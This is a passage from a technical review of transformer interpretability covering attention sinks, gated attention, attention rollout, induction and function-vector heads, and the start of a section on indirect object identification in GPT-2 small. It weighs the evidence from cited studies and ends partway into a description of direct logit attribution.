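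In BERT, the classification token, separators and punctuation had large attention weights but generally contributed little once Kobayashi and colleagues took the lengths of the transformed vectors into account. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to them most also tended to shrink their vectors most. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This is good evidence for the no-op account. It also shows that weights mislead most for separators, because their short vectors systematically offset the large weights, while vector length adds only some noise for ordinary words.

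The correction also revealed that BERT reduces the contribution of frequent words through the OV circuit, an effect that attention plots don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German–English translation transformer against human-made word alignments. They matched words first by the largest attention weight, then by the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the second method lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0, compared with 28.4 for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Averaged over all layers, the rate fell only from 68.5 to 60.4. Correcting for vector length helps, but most layers of this model don't align words by either measure.

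### The first token in language models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens as it generates text. An obvious way to use less memory is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

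| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The model failed without the first few tokens, although they were thousands of words back. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model depended on the tokens' position, not their content. The attention patterns of the smaller Llama-2-7B fit this result. Its first two layers attend mainly to recent tokens, and from the third layer on its heads attend heavily to the first token.

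A token that delivers almost nothing can still be indispensable because softmax weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a first token whose transformed vector is close to zero, and spreads the other 0.05 over the rest of the text. If we delete the first token, each remaining weight becomes 20 times as large. The head was adding almost nothing to the residual stream, and now it adds a vector 20 times as long. Blocking attention to a sink therefore also amplifies what the head takes from other tokens, so a large effect is not evidence that the sink carried content.

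Sinks also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya averaged attention weights over layers, heads and positions to measure how attention falls off with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average jumped at a distance of exactly 100 tokens to 3.7 times the average at 5 tokens, because their sampling happened to land on the first position of the text. They excluded that distance from the analysis.

### Why sinks form

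Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the excess weight must fall on some token, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this argument for an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens, excluding the starting token. At every other position, it must output zero. Any single-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the starting token at every position except the trigger.

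The argument is by contradiction. If the model puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero, the OV circuit has to turn those tokens into vectors close to zero. But the same OV circuit operates at the trigger, where the model needs those tokens' content to compute the average. The model can meet both requirements only by moving that weight to a token whose vector can safely be zero.

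Replacing the softmax with ReLU sets negative scores to zero and removes the requirement that the weights sum to 1, so a model can solve the task without putting any weight on the starting token. Ran-Milo's trained models behaved as the theory predicts. For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the language model Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the starting token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the starting token had the shortest.

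Barbero and colleagues also proposed that sinks benefit the model as a whole. Every attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors increasingly alike, an effect they call over-mixing. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little, so sinks should help keep the vectors distinct. If so, sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

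In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model put an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the models trained on 128-token contexts and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although all the models reached a similar validation loss. The small models are better evidence than the Llama models because they differed only in context length.

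In their most direct test, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the starting token. This result is harder to interpret because removing that token can damage a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, which they had always trained with the token in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

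Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the first position attracts so much weight. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP writes a few enormous values into the residual stream at that position. The normalization step before each later block then scales the vector down until everything except those values is negligible. The normalized vector is nearly the same whatever the first token is, so its key is nearly constant and later queries can reliably match it. In each of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced these values when placed first.

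Enormous activations are one way to make a sink, but sinks can also form without them. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, including one with a second normalization step after each block. This step reduced the largest activations from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Head size had a much larger effect. Only 4.1% of heads had a sink when each head had 8 dimensions, compared with 46.0% at 128 dimensions. They argue that larger heads have enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys.

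### Whether a sink can carry information

*BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. Whether a sink can do this depends on the model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that, under a causal mask, attention never updates the first token with information from other tokens. If the model always starts with the same special token, then at each layer the vector at that position is the same for every input. A head that attends to it can add a constant to the residual stream but cannot move any information about the text.

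This argument does not cover sinks at later positions or in models without a causal mask. In a vision model, a sink often falls on a background patch, which can receive information from the whole image. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, also have sinks that aren't tied to the first position. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), these sinks move from step to step and often fall on blank or masked tokens, but the current sink consistently has the smallest norm. Determining whether a particular sink carries little information requires examining the vectors.

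### Models with gated attention

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a different switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate to each head:

$$o_t = W_O \Big( g_t \odot \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} W_V x_i \Big), \qquad g_t = \sigma(W_g x_t).$$

The gate $g_t$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the head's output, and $\odot$ multiplies the gate and the output elementwise. The model computes the gate from the current position $t$. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qiu and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter models with several kinds of gate and measured the average share of attention on the first token.

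| Gate | First-token share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head, set by the current position | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values, set by the attended position | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current position and can close. A gate that cannot go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact. The no-op account predicts these results, and they are the strongest evidence for it because the models differ in little else. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models, where gates for each head or dimension eliminated sinks if they depended on the current hidden state, but fixed gates left strong sinks.

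Barbero and colleagues argued that models need sinks to learn to use long contexts. But after Qiu and colleagues extended their models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, compared with 31.65 for the ungated one. A model may well need some way to limit over-mixing, but a sink is not the only way.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, failed to reproduce the effect of gating in models of about one million parameters. They acknowledge that results from models this small are weak evidence about large ones. They also report that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses gated attention in its 24 global attention layers, so gating is no longer confined to experiments. Ran-Milo notes that Mamba-based models also lack sinks.

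Heatmaps of gated models look cleaner, but they don't show the gate, $g_t$. A head can put 0.9 of its weight on an informative word and deliver almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. A bright first column at least suggests that a head is idle in an ungated model, but in a gated model that information is in $g_t$, so a measure of the kind Kobayashi and colleagues proposed has to include it.

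### Mixing across layers

Correcting for vector length shows how much a head takes from a position in one layer, but not which input tokens that information came from, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* illustrates the problem with a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". The attention patterns differed between positions in the first few layers, but the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. By then many positions may hold similar information, so it matters less which one a head reads.

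Attention rollout, which the background section introduced, tries to trace the weights back to the input. With $P^{\ell}$ for the attention pattern of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix $I$ for the residual stream, the calculation is:

$$A^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2} P^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{L} A^{L-1} \cdots A^{1}.$$

Row $t$ of $R$ gives each input token's share of the final vector at position $t$. For example, in a model with two layers and three tokens, row 3 gives the share of each of the three tokens in the final vector at position 3.

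| Layer and position | Attention weights | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.45, 0.55, 0 |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, position 3 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |

The share of token 1 is 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.285. The same calculation gives 0.275 for token 2 and 0.44 for token 3. In layer 2, position 3 puts eight times as much weight on position 2 as on position 1, but rollout gives token 1 a slightly larger share than token 2 because token 1 already had a 0.45 share in position 2.

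These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the residual stream and the attention block each supply half of every vector. Without the identity matrix, token 1 would get 0.84. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, so it counts a weight of 0.8 on a value vector near zero as 80% of what the head moves. It ignores what the MLPs do at each position. Because every entry of $R$ is zero or positive, rollout cannot represent two contributions that cancel, or a token that makes the answer less likely.

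Rollout ignores the values, which is an especially serious problem when there are sinks. In a causal model the first token attends only to itself, so whatever share rollout assigns to it in one layer stays there. If every later position puts a weight $s$ on the first token in each of $L$ layers, rollout gives that token a share of $1 - (1 - s/2)^L$. With 12 layers and the 46.7% weight that Qiu and colleagues measured, the share is 96%, even though the token may contribute almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout for models without a causal mask, and warned that in causal models it would be biased towards the first tokens unless researchers corrected for how many positions each token can attend to.

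A similar sum over paths appears in the theory of over-mixing. Barbero and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much a small change in one token can alter the final vector at another position, treating the attention weights as fixed. To get the bound, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two positions, add up these products, and multiply the total by a constant. Rollout uses nearly the same sum as an estimate of influence, which is a much stronger claim than an upper bound.

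### Tests of rollout

Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with two measures of each word's importance: the change in the prediction after replacing the word with an "unknown" token, and the gradient. The table gives the average rank correlations for the last layer. It also includes results for attention flow, their alternative method based on pipe capacities.

| Model and importance measure | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
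|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, word replacement | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradient | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT on film reviews, gradient | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the first row, rollout did much better than raw attention. For this small model, though, it did hardly better than the raw weights of the first layer alone, which had a correlation of 0.69 with the same measure. In that layer, each position still mostly stands for its own token. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, neither method agreed much with the gradient.

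*AtMan* (2023) found that rollout performed worse than its own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the prediction. Both methods were scored by how well they located the relevant part of an image or passage. On the image collection OpenImages, rollout had a mean average precision of 43.6 and a recall of 1.3, compared with 65.5 and 13.7 for AtMan. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout had a precision of 23.1 and a recall of 53.4, compared with 73.7 and 93.4 for AtMan. AtMan's developers were testing their own method, and they used causal models, which rollout was not designed for. They suspected that the causal mask caused the large artefacts they saw on the last two image patches. The gap is still wide enough to make unmodified rollout a poor choice for such models.

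Even in vision transformers, which usually have no causal mask, rollout produces the same map whichever class the model favours, so it can't show why the model chose one label over another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but keeps rollout as the closest available readout of the routing matrices. *GMAR* (2025) instead uses gradients to weight each head in the rollout, which adds information about the prediction that the attention weights do not contain.

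## Induction heads: a copying mechanism found from its attention pattern

Some attention patterns have led researchers to mechanisms they could then confirm in a model's weights. The best known is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "San Antonio", an induction head at a later "San" attends to "Antonio" and makes it a more likely prediction. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which was small enough to trace how one head depends on another. Other researchers have since used the same pattern to identify induction heads in much larger models and tested how much of those models' behaviour depends on them.

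### Two heads that copy a name

Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Antonio" after the text "They flew to San Antonio because San". This example treats each word as one token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Antonio", it reads "San" and adds a vector to the residual stream that identifies "San" as the preceding token.
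2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the last "San" and a key at every position. The key at "Antonio" now contains the information that "San" came before it, so it matches the query and gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "Antonio".

At the position of "Antonio", the induction head's key depends on the previous token, while its value depends on "Antonio" itself.

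Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $C$ the OV circuit of the previous-token head. If we leave out normalization, other heads and whatever the first layer adds at position $t$, the induction head's attention score is

$$s_{ti} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; e_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \,\big(e_i + C\, e_{i-1}\big).$$

The term with $e_{i-1}$ is large when the token before position $i$ is the same as the token at position $t$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head changes the keys of a later one. A head can also change a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition).

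A model with one layer has no earlier head to supply the second term. Its heads can still copy, and 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly did, but where each head attends has to be based on the tokens themselves. A head at "San" can attend to "Antonio" only if the model learned in training that "Antonio" often follows "San". An induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied do nothing and attend to the first token, which serves as an attention sink.

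Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern on a paragraph from *Harry Potter*, where certain heads attended to earlier pieces of names such as "Dursley" just before the model had to repeat them. A single familiar paragraph is weak evidence, so they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that came next.

Elhage and colleagues also used the weight matrices to test whether the heads copy the tokens they attend to. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in the part of the QK circuit that matches tokens and in the OV circuit, as the proposed mechanism requires. They warn that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, because such a matrix can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

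The researchers later corrected an error in their diagram of which heads feed into which. The previous-token head was as important as they had thought, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism is even more complex in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

In this case, the second head's attention pattern correctly shows that the prediction came from "Antonio". The first head's pattern is much less helpful. It shows a line of bright cells one step off the diagonal, and a reader who saw only that line would have no reason to connect it with repeated names. Gradient-based saliency methods can also fail to reveal the connection. When an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key hardly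 changes the weight. These methods may then give little importance to the first "San", although the match depends on it.

### The induction score

To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers give it $N$ random tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again. They then measure how much attention each head pays to the token that an induction head should attend to. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score of a head as

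$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} \alpha_{i,\,i-N+1},$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The earlier copy of the token at position $i$ is at position $i-N$, so the token that followed it is at $i-N+1$.

With $N = 4$, the sequence is A B C D A B C D. Suppose a head has the following weights.

| Position in the second copy | Target position | Weight |
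|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 2 (B) | 0.9 |
| 6 (B) | 3 (C) | 0.8 |
| 7 (C) | 4 (D) | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. The formula leaves out position 8 because D is the last token of the first copy. On a plot, a head with a high score has a bright stripe parallel to the diagonal.

High scores are common even in small models. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest-scoring heads of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

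The score uses only attention weights, so it tests only half of the mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that should come next, and its output raises that token's logit. Many later studies rank heads by the first property alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) justifies this by citing evidence that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying would not separate induction heads from the rest. This choice is practical, but it means that these studies identify "induction heads" only by their attention pattern.

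### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two main ways. Few-shot accuracy tests whether a model can perform a task after seeing several solved examples in the prompt. The other measure compares how well a model predicts tokens early and late in a text. Olsson and colleagues used the second measure, taking the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific ability.

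"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 transformers over the course of training and reports more than 50,000 attention head ablations. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase change, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Induction heads formed during this change, and the models acquired most of their in-context learning ability. Altering the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training shifted the improvement in in-context learning with them. In small trained models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

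Their other three arguments were about how far the result extends. They observed that some heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract kinds of matching. They argued that the known mechanism could plausibly support this, since a key can resemble a query without matching it exactly. They found that many measurements change smoothly between small and large models, so the simplest explanation is that both use the same mechanism.

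Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and their evidence that these heads account for most of it.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some contribution | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

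They considered the evidence weaker for large models because many layers and MLPs make the exact circuitry much harder to work out. The evidence for those models was therefore mainly about timing, and anything else that forms during the same phase change would fit the timing equally well.

*Reading Without a Reader* found that zeroing the single highest-scoring induction head lowered performance on a test of in-context copying in the small models, but zeroing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage. In Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, the drop was 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP. An MLP is a much larger component than one head, so this doesn't show that the MLP is more important for copying. The results do show that the head contributes to copying but does not work alone. Across the eight models, those with a higher top induction score tended to gain more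 from context (a rank correlation of 0.57), but with so few models the result was not statistically significant.

### Function-vector heads

A different kind of head may matter more than induction heads for learning a task from examples. When a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, certain heads produce a vector that represents the task of naming a country's capital. Adding this function vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

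Function-vector heads are identified by activation patching. For each task, a head's output is averaged over prompts with correct examples. The answers in the examples are then shuffled so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and the head's output is replaced with the saved average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer. This score measures an effect on the model's output, whereas the induction score measures only attention.

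The induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top heads of either kind were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, so an ablation that removes many induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads as well.

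Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They mean-ablated 1% to 20% of a model's heads, with randomly chosen heads as a control, and tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. When they spared no heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above one billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

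The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between early and late loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

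With this correction, the result shows only that these tasks don't require heads with a high induction score and a low function-vector score. Heads that score highly on both might still use the induction mechanism, and other heads may have compensated for the ones removed.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads during training. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one. If so, a head that shows an induction attention pattern can later develop a different function.

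In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablation test on three new models in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. All three had a final depth of 36 layers and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a standard model with three billion parameters. The second, a grown model, started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of layers, with the copies then trained separately. The third, a looped model, applied the same eight layers twice in each pass.

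In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the difference between early and late loss. This matches Yin and Steinhardt's finding. However, when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the standard model on both measures. The looped model's top induction scores at the end of training were close to the standard model's, so two models can have similar induction patterns but depend on them to different degrees.

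The 12 heads with the highest induction scores in the grown model, out of 576, came from only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from just two of those four. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between the models may be due to chance.

Their results also show that a smaller difference between early and late loss doesn't necessarily mean a model has become worse at using context. During training, the difference shrank in all three models because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. Measuring the damage at each position avoids this problem. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early part of the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger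 in the grown and looped models.

### Training models to have stronger induction heads

If induction heads are useful for in-context learning, a model that develops more of them should learn better from its prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding repeated sequences to the training data. Each sequence contained 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of an insertion before each text fell from 50% at the start of training to zero by the end. They compared the resulting models with models trained on natural text alone with the same amount of computation.

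At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the repeated sequences made induction heads appear two to three layers earlier and in slightly larger numbers, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text clearly did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz then set the output of the highest-scoring induction head in each layer to zero, leaving its attention weights unchanged. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. The table shows the change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

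| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With repeats: induction heads removed | With repeats: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the model trained on natural text more than the one trained on repeats. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on repeats produces redundant induction heads, while training on natural text produces fewer, but the model needs them.

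This conclusion goes somewhat further than the ablations support. At 0.5 billion parameters, the comparison reverses after accounting for the control, since the extra loss from removing induction heads instead of random ones is 10.4 percentage points for the natural-text model and 14.1 for the model trained with repeats. At one billion parameters, the natural-text model had the stronger induction heads in its early layers, so its greater reliance on them is to be expected. The method also removes one head from every layer, whether or not that layer has an induction head. Of the 30 heads removed from each of the largest models, only 12 had a measurable induction score in the natural-text model, and only six in the model trained with repeats.

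The behavioural result is more secure. Repeated sequences strengthened the attention signature in the two smaller models without making them better at few-shot tasks.

### Context-matching heads

The basic mechanism works less well when a token has had more than one successor. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a simple induction head at the next "San" has two equally good matches. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text that mentioned both cities, linked San Antonio with the Alamo, mentioned the Alamo again, and ended with "San". An induction head in layer 2 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio". Averages over 32 such prompts showed the same difference.

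To study how the later heads choose, Saanum and colleagues built sequences from random tokens arranged in a few fixed orders. In one order, c might come before a, and in another before b. To predict the next token, the model had to identify the current order. All three Qwen2.5 models they tested, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to do this from the sequence itself.

Setting the outputs of all the induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance level. The largest model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so for this task the models depended on the heads identified by the attention score.

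Saanum and colleagues next looked for heads that supply the context. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the outputs of heads to detect whether the current stretch of tokens was in the same order as the previous one. They call heads context-matching if this could be detected from their output. One of them, head 4 in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looks like an ordinary previous-token head because it attends from each token to the one just before it.

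Saanum and colleagues set this head's output to zero and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the ones from the right context. If the ablated head had carried only the preceding token's identity, removing it should have disrupted the basic induction match. Other heads had presumably supplied that identity. The ablated head had supplied information about a longer stretch of text, which earlier layers had already gathered at the preceding position. Its attention pattern, a stripe next to the diagonal, would look the same if it moved only one token's identity.

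The effect extended beyond one pair of heads. Removing every head whose probe was more than 85% accurate sharply reduced the models' prediction accuracy and made their induction heads worse at choosing the right context. Removing random heads did much less damage. Saanum and colleagues reproduced their main results in four other models. The evidence for ordinary language is weaker, because in the "San Antonio" test they recorded attention weights without removing any heads.

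### Recalling items in order

Copying a list in its original order is the behaviour closest to what the induction score measures. Bajaj and colleagues tested it in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between particular words.

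They then removed either the 100 heads with the highest induction scores or 100 random heads from outside the top 300. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probability was 0.0002 without the induction heads and 0.0059 without the random heads. It was 0.014 and 0.069 in Mistral, and 0.0016 and 0.014 in Gemma. Removing random heads often raised the probability above its original level, which suggests that some other heads normally reduce copying. In base Gemma, however, removing either set lowered the probability, from 0.071 to 0.002 without the induction heads and to 0.005 without the random ones.

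Llama showed almost no preference for the next word even with all its heads intact, but it performed nearly perfectly when the prompt contained examples of the task. In this second experiment, each prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy in the same order, and the model had to copy a new list. The table gives the probability of the correct next letter. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably.

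| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

In all four models, copying depended more on the induction heads than on random ones. The difference was largest in the instruction-tuned models, where removing 50 random heads hardly mattered. For Qwen, the comparison is no longer useful at 100 heads. The instruction-tuned version fell to 0.00 with 100 random heads removed and to 0.25 with 100 induction heads removed, so removing that many heads evidently breaks the model whichever ones are chosen.

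Llama's results also show that an induction score measured on one kind of input doesn't predict when a model will copy. The same model did not use the repeated word in a list of 500, but it relied on its induction heads once the prompt had demonstrated copying. Ranking heads by this score may also be less selective than usual here, since Bajaj and colleagues report that most heads in these models had similar scores.

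Doan and colleagues found an even greater sensitivity in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, on a task that required the model to recognize patterns without copying them. The model saw ten labelled examples, then classified a short string by whether it followed a pattern, such as the repetition in "XHXH". Removing three or more of the top induction heads reduced recall on strings with a pattern by about 75% to 77%. But removing three heads also improved recall on strings without a pattern, so part of the drop may come from the model answering "no pattern" more often. As they removed more heads, the model began producing broken outputs, which makes the larger ablations hard to interpret.

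Doan and colleagues also found MLP neurons that become more active when the model generates repetitive text. Silencing up to 250 of these neurons in the last layers reduced recall on the same strings by as much as 60%. They suggest that the induction heads detect the pattern and then activate these neurons, a step that would not appear in any attention plot.

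## Indirect object identification: giving individual heads a role

Transformers can lose many of their attention heads without getting much worse. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied the output of each head in a translation model by a learned gate, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. In an English–Russian model, they removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads, and BLEU fell by only 0.15. The last heads removed were mostly those with recognizable attention patterns, such as attending to the next word or from a verb to its object.

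Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads in their English–French model made a significant difference when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved the score. The whole translation model could lose about 20% of its heads together before performance fell noticeably, and BERT about 40%. Voita and colleagues could remove more partly because further training let the remaining heads adjust. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) similarly reports that, with two modified versions of the softmax, a simplified mathematical model needed only about one head for each hidden feature in its data.

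Pruning identifies heads that a model can do without, but not what the others contribute. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain what individual heads do in one complete task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

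### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution calculates how much one head's output adds to the logit difference. Since each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components, a head with output $o_h$ adds

$$\Delta_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; o_h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}),$$

where $u$ is a token's vector in the unembedding matrix and $\sigma$ is the scale factor from the final normalization, kept at its original value.

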